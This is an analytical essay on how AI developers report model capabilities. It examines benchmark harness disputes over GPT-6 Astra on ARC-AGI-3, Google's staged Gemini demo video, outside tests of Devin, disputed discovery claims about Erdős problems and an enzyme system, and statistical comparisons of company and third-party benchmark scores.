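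An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that the company had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wants companies to report what they changed about the test, which would easily settle most such suspicions. One of the two hallucination rates is double the other, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the numbers which setup produced which rate.

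The embargoed draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That matches the adapter score at maximum effort in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may have switched to the best score at any effort level before publication.

### Does the harness belong to the capability?

OpenAI argued in July that evaluators should use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because that is how people use the model. It had trained Sol to reason privately and keep that reasoning throughout a task, but the official harness discarded it. A low score under those conditions partly reflects the loss of that reasoning. On this view, the 99.9% score reflects Astra's real capability on these games, while the 62.7% score describes a product few customers would choose.

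The adapter also seems general enough for scores obtained with it to count. TNW notes that it uses documented API features that any developer can call, whereas Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers. The Live Science article also reports that independent researchers think Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism does not apply to ARC-AGI-3, because the two settings manage memory and contain no hints about the games.

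After OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are open to all API users, provided that the evaluator clearly reports the settings and the cost. This was a considerable shift from April, when the foundation wrote that its official leaderboard would use no harness at all.

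ARC Prize still has a good case for keeping the Standard harness. If each company chooses its own setup, a difference between two scores may come from the models or from the harnesses, and Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue". Scores over time are also hard to compare, because a company can improve its harness without improving the model. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve these games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

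However, a common harness can still favor one model over another. Discarding private reasoning greatly hurts a model trained to reason privately but has little effect on one that reasons mostly in visible text. There was also a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Google's fallback rule similarly gave one model an advantage on MMLU, even though the procedure was the same for both.

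Both positions are valid because they concern different quantities. When a developer ships a general harness with the model, customers get both, so the higher score fairly measures the product. However, it does not fairly measure how much better the model is than another that ran without the same harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores under separate labels.

### Which score to use in a forecast

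The 99.9% score is more relevant for forecasting what businesses will be able to do with Astra over the next few months, since a business that builds on OpenAI's API can use the same settings. A business that connects Astra to older software, which discards the reasoning after each step, should expect a result closer to the lower score. Both scores come from closed games with fixed rules, and success in them may not carry over to office work. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and Sol scores 60.9.

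The Standard score is better for judging the pace of progress or which company leads. Under its minimal common interface, the best score was 0.5% at the benchmark's launch in March, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. Adding the 99.9% to that series would count a change of harness as nearly seven weeks of model progress at the July-to-September pace. It would also leave almost no room to measure the next model, whereas Standard scores can still show differences between better models.

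How much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is due to the model and how much to the harness depends on which is switched first. Switching models first, under the Standard harness, adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds 37. If the harness is switched first and Sol's score nearly triples on the Semi-Private games, as it did on the public ones, it would reach about 22%. The adapter would then account for 15 points and the new model for 77. A forecaster who wants to isolate OpenAI's progress needs Sol's adapter score on the Semi-Private set.

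Forecasting questions also need to name the harness. If a question had asked whether any model would score above 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the answer would have become yes on 3 September with the Provider Adapter but remained no with the Standard harness. A forecaster who had predicted Astra's abilities perfectly could still have been marked wrong.

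## Demonstrations and claims that outsiders cannot repeat

Companies promote their models with videos, anecdotes and discoveries as well as benchmark scores. A benchmark score, even one from a harness that favors the model, is based on a specific number of tasks and a rule for grading them. The other claims usually have neither, and outsiders often can't repeat them because they lack the model, the prompts or the company's internal records.

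When Google announced Gemini in December 2023, it published a benchmark score and a demonstration video. Gemini Ultra's score on MMLU relied on 32 chains of reasoning per question. The video, "Hands-on with Gemini," drew far more attention than the score.

### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

In the video, a person draws, holds up objects and moves things on a table while talking to Gemini, which answers aloud almost immediately. Gemini comments on a line as it becomes a drawing of a duck, and it follows a ball hidden under shuffled cups. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video as the best way to understand Gemini's abilities.

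The conversation in Google's Gemini demo video never took place. Google told Bloomberg, and later the BBC, that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The voices were added later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023). Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) quotes a caveat from the video's YouTube description, "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", which would have led a viewer to assume that the real conversation was slower and wordier.

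One scene shows how much this changed. The person puts down a world map and asks Gemini to come up with a game based on what it sees. Gemini appears to invent "guess the country", gives a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and recognises that the person's finger is on Australia. Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, a post for developers that Google published the same day, gives the prompts for this game:

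| Step | What the video appears to show | What the developer post describes |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and rules | Gemini invents the game | Google typed the rules, including that the player would point at a map |
| Example round | none | Google typed a clue for Greenland and supplied one photo labelled incorrect and one labelled correct |
| Clue | Gemini speaks a clue about Australia | Gemini wrote a clue about Australia |
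| Guess | Gemini watches the finger move | Gemini judged two still photos, one of a finger on Brazil and one of a finger on Australia |

The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* concludes that Gemini did not invent the game. That may be slightly too strong. Chen introduces his examples as "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so Google could have asked Gemini for a game idea in a separate run. Still, Gemini appeared to need no instructions in the video, but the only version of the game that Google documented relied on typed rules and a worked example.

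The cups scene had similar help. Google typed the position of the ball, showed two swaps with the resulting positions written out, and asked Gemini about a third. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes failed at this game, especially when the person swapped two empty cups, but he gives no failure rate. His post also shows that Gemini, given only a photo of a fist, mistook it for a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when one prompt included all three hand positions and a typed hint that this was a game.

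Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot Bard, defended the video at a conference. "The video is completely real," she said, according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, adding that all the prompts and responses were real too. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, made the more modest claim that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". He also posted a second clip, in which Gemini was given a still image and a typed question and took four to five seconds to answer in text.

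Gemini apparently did produce those answers to some form of those prompts, so Hsiao's defence is fair on that point. Google also explained its method on launch day, much as OpenAI showed o3's lower FrontierMath score and Meta labelled its chat version of Maverick. But the video was impressive because Gemini seemed to watch and listen, and it was doing neither. The public could not check the demonstration because Google did not plan to release Gemini Ultra until the following year, and Bard was running the weaker Gemini Pro.

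Google gave developers a live interface for speech and video in December 2024, with Gemini 2.0. In the spring of 2025, it let Gemini app users talk with the model about what their phone's camera showed. The video therefore came about a year before developers could build what it showed and roughly 16 months before ordinary users could do it. It turned out to be a fairly accurate forecast, but many viewers thought it showed a working product.

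### What one success proves

A demonstration proves that a model did something at least once, under whatever conditions the company arranged. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies here too, with p as the model's success rate per attempt and k as the number of independent attempts. But the audience usually doesn't know k, and the chance of at least one success depends heavily on it:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
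|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten will thus give a company with 20 takes a usable video 88% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 10%. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and it works, that result is nine times as likely at the higher rate, so her confidence in the higher rate should rise from 50% to 90%. If the company instead made 20 attempts and showed the best one, at least one success was almost certain at the higher rate and 88% likely at the lower one, so her confidence should rise only to 53%. For a polished video with an unknown number of takes, the right figure could be anywhere from 53% to 90%.

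Choosing the best take of a demonstration is like choosing the best of many model variants on LMArena, but it can mislead more because it can make a model that nearly always fails seem to succeed every time.

The company also chooses the task. If a model always succeeds on 5% of tasks and always fails on the rest, a company that tries 20 different tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A customer is worse off with this model than with one that succeeds at random 5% of the time, because retrying a failed task never helps.

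Android Authority argues that people should take a demonstration at face value only if it is performed before a live audience. A live audience rules out editing, but presenters can still rehearse until they know which requests work. Letting someone outside the company pick the task on the spot would therefore help more.

A single success still shows that p is above zero, which is useful to know if most people thought the task was impossible for a machine.

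### Devin, from one video to 30 tasks

Cognition, an AI company, introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. One launch video showed it completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Few people could use Devin at first, so most of the early excitement was based on such videos.

A team at a small AI research company later gave it 20 real tasks over a month and published every result in Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025):

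| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin succeeded in three of 20 tasks, or 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 5% to 36%. The failures often took a lot of time. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. In a case the team counted as inconclusive, Devin worked for more than a day on something the hosting service doesn't support and made up features along the way.

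The team's first two tasks both succeeded, so an enthusiastic post written at that point could have been entirely true. The team also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, which makes a tool with a low success rate much harder to use.

At a success rate of 15%, a company that tried 15 different tasks would have a 91% chance of at least one success to film. There is no evidence that Cognition chose its video this way, but the video would look the same if it had.

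A developer at Liquid AI, another AI company, got similar results. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes how he spent $212 on 10 tasks. Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. Across the two tests, Devin fully completed 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%.

Cognition's own launch-day score was close to this. According to Answer.AI, the company claimed that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the software problems in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems. The match is partly luck, since the outside testers used different tasks and a later version of Devin. But that score meant Devin failed on about six of every seven problems, so someone who relied on it and ignored the videos would have known roughly what to expect.

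A tool with a low completion rate can still be useful. Four months after his disappointing test, the same developer wrote *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) to explain why Liquid AI had kept its subscription. He had learned to break large functions into smaller ones that were easier to test, and to expect Devin to do 30–50% of the work. Forecasters can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same agent depending on whether they measure how many tasks it finishes or how much of the work it does.

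### The Erdős problems

A model's reliability matters less when the claim is a discovery. If a model fails 999 times and then produces a correct proof of an open conjecture, the proof still holds. Others need to know whether the result is correct and new, and how much of it came from the model.

Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that tracks these problems, objected because his site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the same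 results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions.

So the solutions were correct but not new. Finding an obscure paper that an expert on the subject has missed is a valuable skill, and OpenAI could have advertised it as such. But it is little evidence that a model can do original mathematics, which is what readers thought Weil's post showed.

The correction came quickly because all the evidence was public. Bloom needed only the papers GPT-5 had found, not access to the model. Later disputes have been harder to settle. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical puzzle. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a leading mathematician pointed out he had been using the company's AI to work on the problem for some time. Outsiders can't trace any influence his work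 may have had on the result by searching the literature.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

The same question arose in biology in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that the models did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also first drew attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

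Anthropic's scientists started by giving the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to look for interesting new ones in large databases of gene sequences. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. The agents found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those down to 20. One agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme's gene contained a long series of regularly spaced repeats.

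Anthropic disclosed the size of this search, which produced one striking result from 3,500 candidates. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at the company, describes the system as an enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeated units, each about 200 letters of DNA long. The scientists call it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. They found it in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

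The report's claims are more cautious than some of the publicity. Nobody yet knows what ART does, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who found the results "very interesting" but noted they don't demonstrate gene editing.

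Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and his group calls them "jumbotrons". A company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. According to The Irish Times, the group had identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published this work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude.

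Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company had already said that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and had claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the wider system.

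The two accounts of whether the array was new are compatible, because it was apparently new to the published literature but not to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. If Mestre's account is right, it strengthens part of Anthropic's claim, because a second group had independently found the same pattern in the same kind of virus.

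There is little evidence that Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre. The New York Times, which first published the Irish Times article, reviewed his messages and files and found that they seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. That supports his account of what he told Claude, but it doesn't show that the information reached a later model. Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work.

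Yoon and colleagues present evidence for the opposite view. They write that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats, and they trace this behaviour to internal signals in the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes a discovery from the raw data plausible but doesn't quite rule out a leak, because a model that vaguely remembered Mestre's drafts would also have to read the DNA, and the same signals would presumably respond.

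Mestre could easily test for a leak himself by asking Claude, without giving it any databases, about details that appear only in his unpublished drafts. Correct and specific answers would be strong evidence of a leak. Wrong answers would be weaker evidence against one, because a model can be influenced by a text it can't recite. He could also give the same databases and instructions to a different company's model that has never seen the drafts. If it flagged the same array, a leak would no longer be needed to explain Claude's success.

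Mestre thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The first author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Their expertise could have shaped the choice of enzyme family, the examples and the choice of finalist. According to The Irish Times, the report does not include the scientists' exact prompts, so their contribution is hard to judge.

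Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because the system received a broad direction and had to decide what was interesting. That seems right for this one step, which Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. People did all the laboratory experiments that followed, and those experiments will show whether the pattern matters.

### Companies' measurements of their own research

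Outsiders can see enough of a discovery to debate it, but they usually see only the result when a company measures how much of its own AI research its models do. Forecasters care a great deal about these figures because AI that speeds up AI research could make all other progress faster.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

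The same month, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. As Anthropic uses the term, Claude can "lead" work under human supervision.

A share like this can rise for several reasons. Suppose a company has 100 projects led by people, and the index counts every project equally. If the company adds 35 small projects that are worth doing only because cheap agents can lead them, AI will lead 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, although people still lead 100. The same 26% could mean that agents had taken over a quarter of the company's most important research. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what counts as a unit of work, how the index weights it and what Claude must do to lead it.

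Outsiders also cannot reproduce the results that companies report in anecdotes. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution.

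### What outside tests of AI research measure

Kirgis and colleagues tested a related ability directly. They took the central questions of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public, and had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 write a paper on each. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and six days, including an extension. One or more of the original authors graded each of the agent's papers.

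The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all of the engineering, including literature searches, broken servers and hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents showed weaker judgment, beginning with reasonable ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropping them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats rather than changing their approach. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

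A second setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but failed on one of the questions in much the same way, which makes it less likely that a badly chosen harness caused the first two failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are very weak evidence against the estimate. The reviewers' comments and the repeated mistakes are stronger evidence. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's core team also publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, a bias they disclose.

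Epoch AI's newer benchmark, InnovationEval, tests whether frontier models can automate AI research and development. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) wrote in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the short answer was "not yet".

These results do not refute the companies' figures, because the tasks and the amount of human help differed. Anthropic's index concerns a share of the work inside one company, where people can choose suitable tasks for Claude and step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks under supervision. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a complete and original answer to an open question, without help on the research itself. An agent that does all the engineering but chooses the wrong experiments could do a large share of a laboratory's work and still never write an acceptable paper alone. The contrast was milder with Devin, which one developer came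 to rely on for a third to a half of the work after seeing it finish one task in ten.

Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's best systems. Anthropic can use its strongest systems internally, but it deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Even an exact repeat of the experiment would therefore not show how capable the systems available to Anthropic's researchers are.

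Models may also be able to speed up AI progress without passing the outside tests. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that research could speed up without agents that can handle open-ended questions, since much of the work may consist of improving results on a known measure. A company's output could then rise sharply while its models kept failing tests like theirs. But if judgment about which experiments to run is what limits progress, automating a high share of the work would speed up research much less than the percentage suggests.

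The acceptance of a machine-written paper is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were submitted. A developer can submit many papers, announce the one that gets in and not mention the others. Conference reviewing is noisy enough for this to work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. "The AI Scientist-v2", which describes a system that writes research papers, avoids this ambiguity by reporting that three manuscripts were submitted to a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

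A company could make its internal figures checkable without publishing its research by letting outside auditors draw 200 pieces of work at random and rate them under the company's own definition. If they also found 26%, the standard error would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to confirm a rise from less than 1%. The auditors could also report whether the work that Claude led was important or trivial.

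## How far company and outside scores differ across many launches

Benchmark scores are easier to check than a company's account of its own research, but the checks that make news are mostly those that find a large gap between the company's score and the outside one. OpenAI's FrontierMath claim for o3 and Maverick's LMArena rating both became famous this way. A forecaster can't infer the usual gap from such cases, and it matters because people mostly rely on the developers' figures. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test many models after release, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that their numbers are not the ones most often cited.

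### Published comparisons

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with its own. For each developer, it used the best-performing model it had tested. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

One of the eight pairs doesn't really belong in the comparison, because Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. In six of the remaining seven pairs, the developer's score was higher than Epoch's, and across all seven the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher.

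Epoch's significance test was also lenient. Its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points mostly reflect chance in which questions were chosen, which largely cancels out here because the developer and Epoch used the same 198 questions. With standard errors that large, a developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by 4 to 6 points before the test would flag it. Epoch also compared only one model per developer, which left out the largest GPQA gap mentioned so far, the 10 points between Anthropic's and Epoch's scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

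A larger study found a larger gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship on AI safety, matched 194 pairs of self-reported and third-party scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. Chinese and American companies did not differ significantly. (The project's front page gives a p-value of 0.29 for that comparison, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13.)

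If the 194 pairs were independent, a confidence interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so many individual gaps must be far from the average of 5.0. SPAR notes that the distribution is skewed towards large gaps in the developers' favour, which pulls the average above the typical gap. SPAR's *How We Built This* uses a Xiaomi model with a gap of 0.2 points as its worked example and calls that gap typical of the mean bias. A gap of 0.2 can't be typical of a mean of 5.0, though it might be close to the median.

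Some of the 5 points probably come from mismatched test conditions. SPAR checked whether each pair of scores used the same prompting, scoring and tools, and had a language model judge when that information was missing. It was often missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports gave about a sixth of them. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems with its method, including a bias towards reasoning variants when several variants shared a model name.

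Reuel and colleagues also found that scores can rarely be compared, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs in their collection of about 102,000 results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. In a broader count of pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and the paper doesn't report how often the developer had the higher score, so these figures measure disagreement rather than inflation.

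### Ten pairs from 2025 and 2026

The table below lists models released in 2025 or 2026 for which the developer and an outside evaluator each published a score on the same benchmark. It excludes cases that drew attention because of the gap between the two scores. The first seven pairs are the valid ones from Epoch AI's study, and the eighth is SPAR's worked example. Artificial Analysis ran the outside tests for the eighth pair and the last two rows. A positive difference means the developer's score was higher.

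| Model and developer | Benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Difference in points | Known difference in setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | none listed |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | none listed |
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | none listed |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Meta | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | none listed |
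| Grok 4, xAI | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | none listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | none listed |
| Qwen 3, Alibaba | GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | none listed |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi | GPQA Diamond | 83.7% | 83.5% | +0.2 | none listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 60% | −2.1 | best effort setting; harness may differ |
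| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 63% | +1.6 | best effort setting; harness may differ |

The median difference is 0.9 points, with a range of −2.1 to +2.8. The developer's score was higher in eight of the ten pairs. If neither side had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. "None listed" doesn't mean the settings matched, because neither side published enough detail to compare them.

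We can learn very little about launches in general from these ten pairs. I would trust them mainly for GPQA Diamond, which eight of the ten use. On that test the model answers a short question with a single letter, so the harness has little effect on the score. The pairs are also a convenience sample, and two of them concern the same model. Even ten pairs drawn at random could easily miss the failures that matter most. If one launch-day score in ten were more than 5 points too high, a random sample of ten would contain no such score 35% of the time.

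Adding three pairs of scores that became news because of their gaps raises the mean difference from 0.8 to 4.8 points, but the median only from 0.9 to 1.6. Two of the pairs are for o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath, where the company and outside scores were 15 and 21 points apart, respectively. The third is for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had claimed 48.9%, and The Decoder reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got 30% in a different harness.

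That is close to SPAR's average of 5.0. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how SPAR and Epoch could both be right, if most launch-day scores are within a point or two of the outside result and a minority are off by 15 points or more.

### Two figures from one test

OpenAI's 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 and Epoch's 97.6% are almost certainly the same result, since the 98% is a rounding of the 97.6% in OpenAI's own table. They should therefore not be counted as an eleventh pair.

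Epoch AI probably did the run. When it tested GPT-5.4 before the model's release, OpenAI had only 28 of the Tier 4 problems. One pass over 28 problems can give 96.4% or 100%, but not the 97.6% that comes from 40 right answers out of 41. OpenAI could not have run the whole tier without Epoch unless Epoch has since given it the remaining problems.

A model can get the same score twice while solving a different set of problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once in the web app and once in Epoch's usual harness. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

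henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported later in September that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every model. That brings the share of problems solved at least once by some model to 100%, but it doesn't change Astra's launch-day score.

ARC-AGI scores have the same problem when used as evidence. ARC Prize runs the tests on its hidden puzzles and companies then quote the results, so agreement between a company's score and ARC Prize's shows only that the company copied the number correctly. Both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from ARC Prize. This practice does help readers, because launch tables now include some scores that an outsider produced.

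### Claims that held up and outside scores that moved

OpenAI's claim that Astra leads in mathematics has held up on a broader measure than FrontierMath. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index that each cover one field. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version and led the general index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

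xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a more mixed case. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for, calls some of the launch charts misleading. xAI had shown higher scores on two school competitions when the model could run Python, although the organisers design those problems for people working by hand. One problem asks for the number of triples of integers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it without code, but a short script solves it easily.

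Outside tests still supported the main claim. Grok 4 scored 88% on three competitions of this kind, compared with the previous best of 85%. The competitions have 105 problems in total, so the lead is only about three problems.

In a third chart, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents in parallel, scored 62% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. xAI's own staff graded the proofs. MathArena, an outside project whose graders don't know which model wrote a proof, could not test Grok 4 Heavy because xAI offered no API for it.

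The standard Grok 4 scored 12% in MathArena's test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of its answers gave a result without a proof. xAI then supplied a short prompt from Grok 4's training, and a second run with that prompt scored 21%. Epoch AI points out that both scores are poor, but a few sentences of prompting nearly doubled an outside evaluator's result.

The choice of API can also lower an outside evaluator's score. Epoch AI cites a measurement by the Chinese company MiniMax, whose model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through MiniMax's own API than through the standard one that many evaluators use. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. An evaluator unaware of such a difference would publish a low score and might conclude that the developer had exaggerated.

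Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with one another too. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of evaluations. In one benchmark, the rerun and HELM used different examples, although both followed the same recipe. In another, HELM's official records contained empty answers from the model Pythia, scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but positive score. Differences of a point or two, like most of those in the table, are therefore too small to count as evidence against a developer.

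### Scores published for rivals

Launch tables usually include competitors' models, and a company's own model looks better when those models score low. The company can copy a rival's published score, which reflects any favourable settings the rival used. It can also run the test itself, but then it decides how much effort to put into getting the best score from the rival's model.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

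Company and outside scores can differ for innocent reasons, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic later listed Astra at 57.9%, which matches OpenAI's own table, so the 2-point gap from Artificial Analysis's 60% is not a sign that Anthropic marked down a competitor. Artificial Analysis runs each of the benchmark's 66 tasks three times, so the gap amounts to about four of 198 attempts and could be due to chance alone. Copied scores can also differ depending on when they were copied. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gave 57.7%, the figure OpenAI first published.

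The evidence for unfairly low baselines comes from research papers rather than product launches. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a team that tried to replicate seven papers, each claiming that reinforcement learning, a training method, had improved a model's reasoning. The team found that the papers had significantly underreported the models' scores before this training, and that much of the improvement disappeared with a proper baseline. A company that tests a competitor's model has the same temptation to underreport its score.

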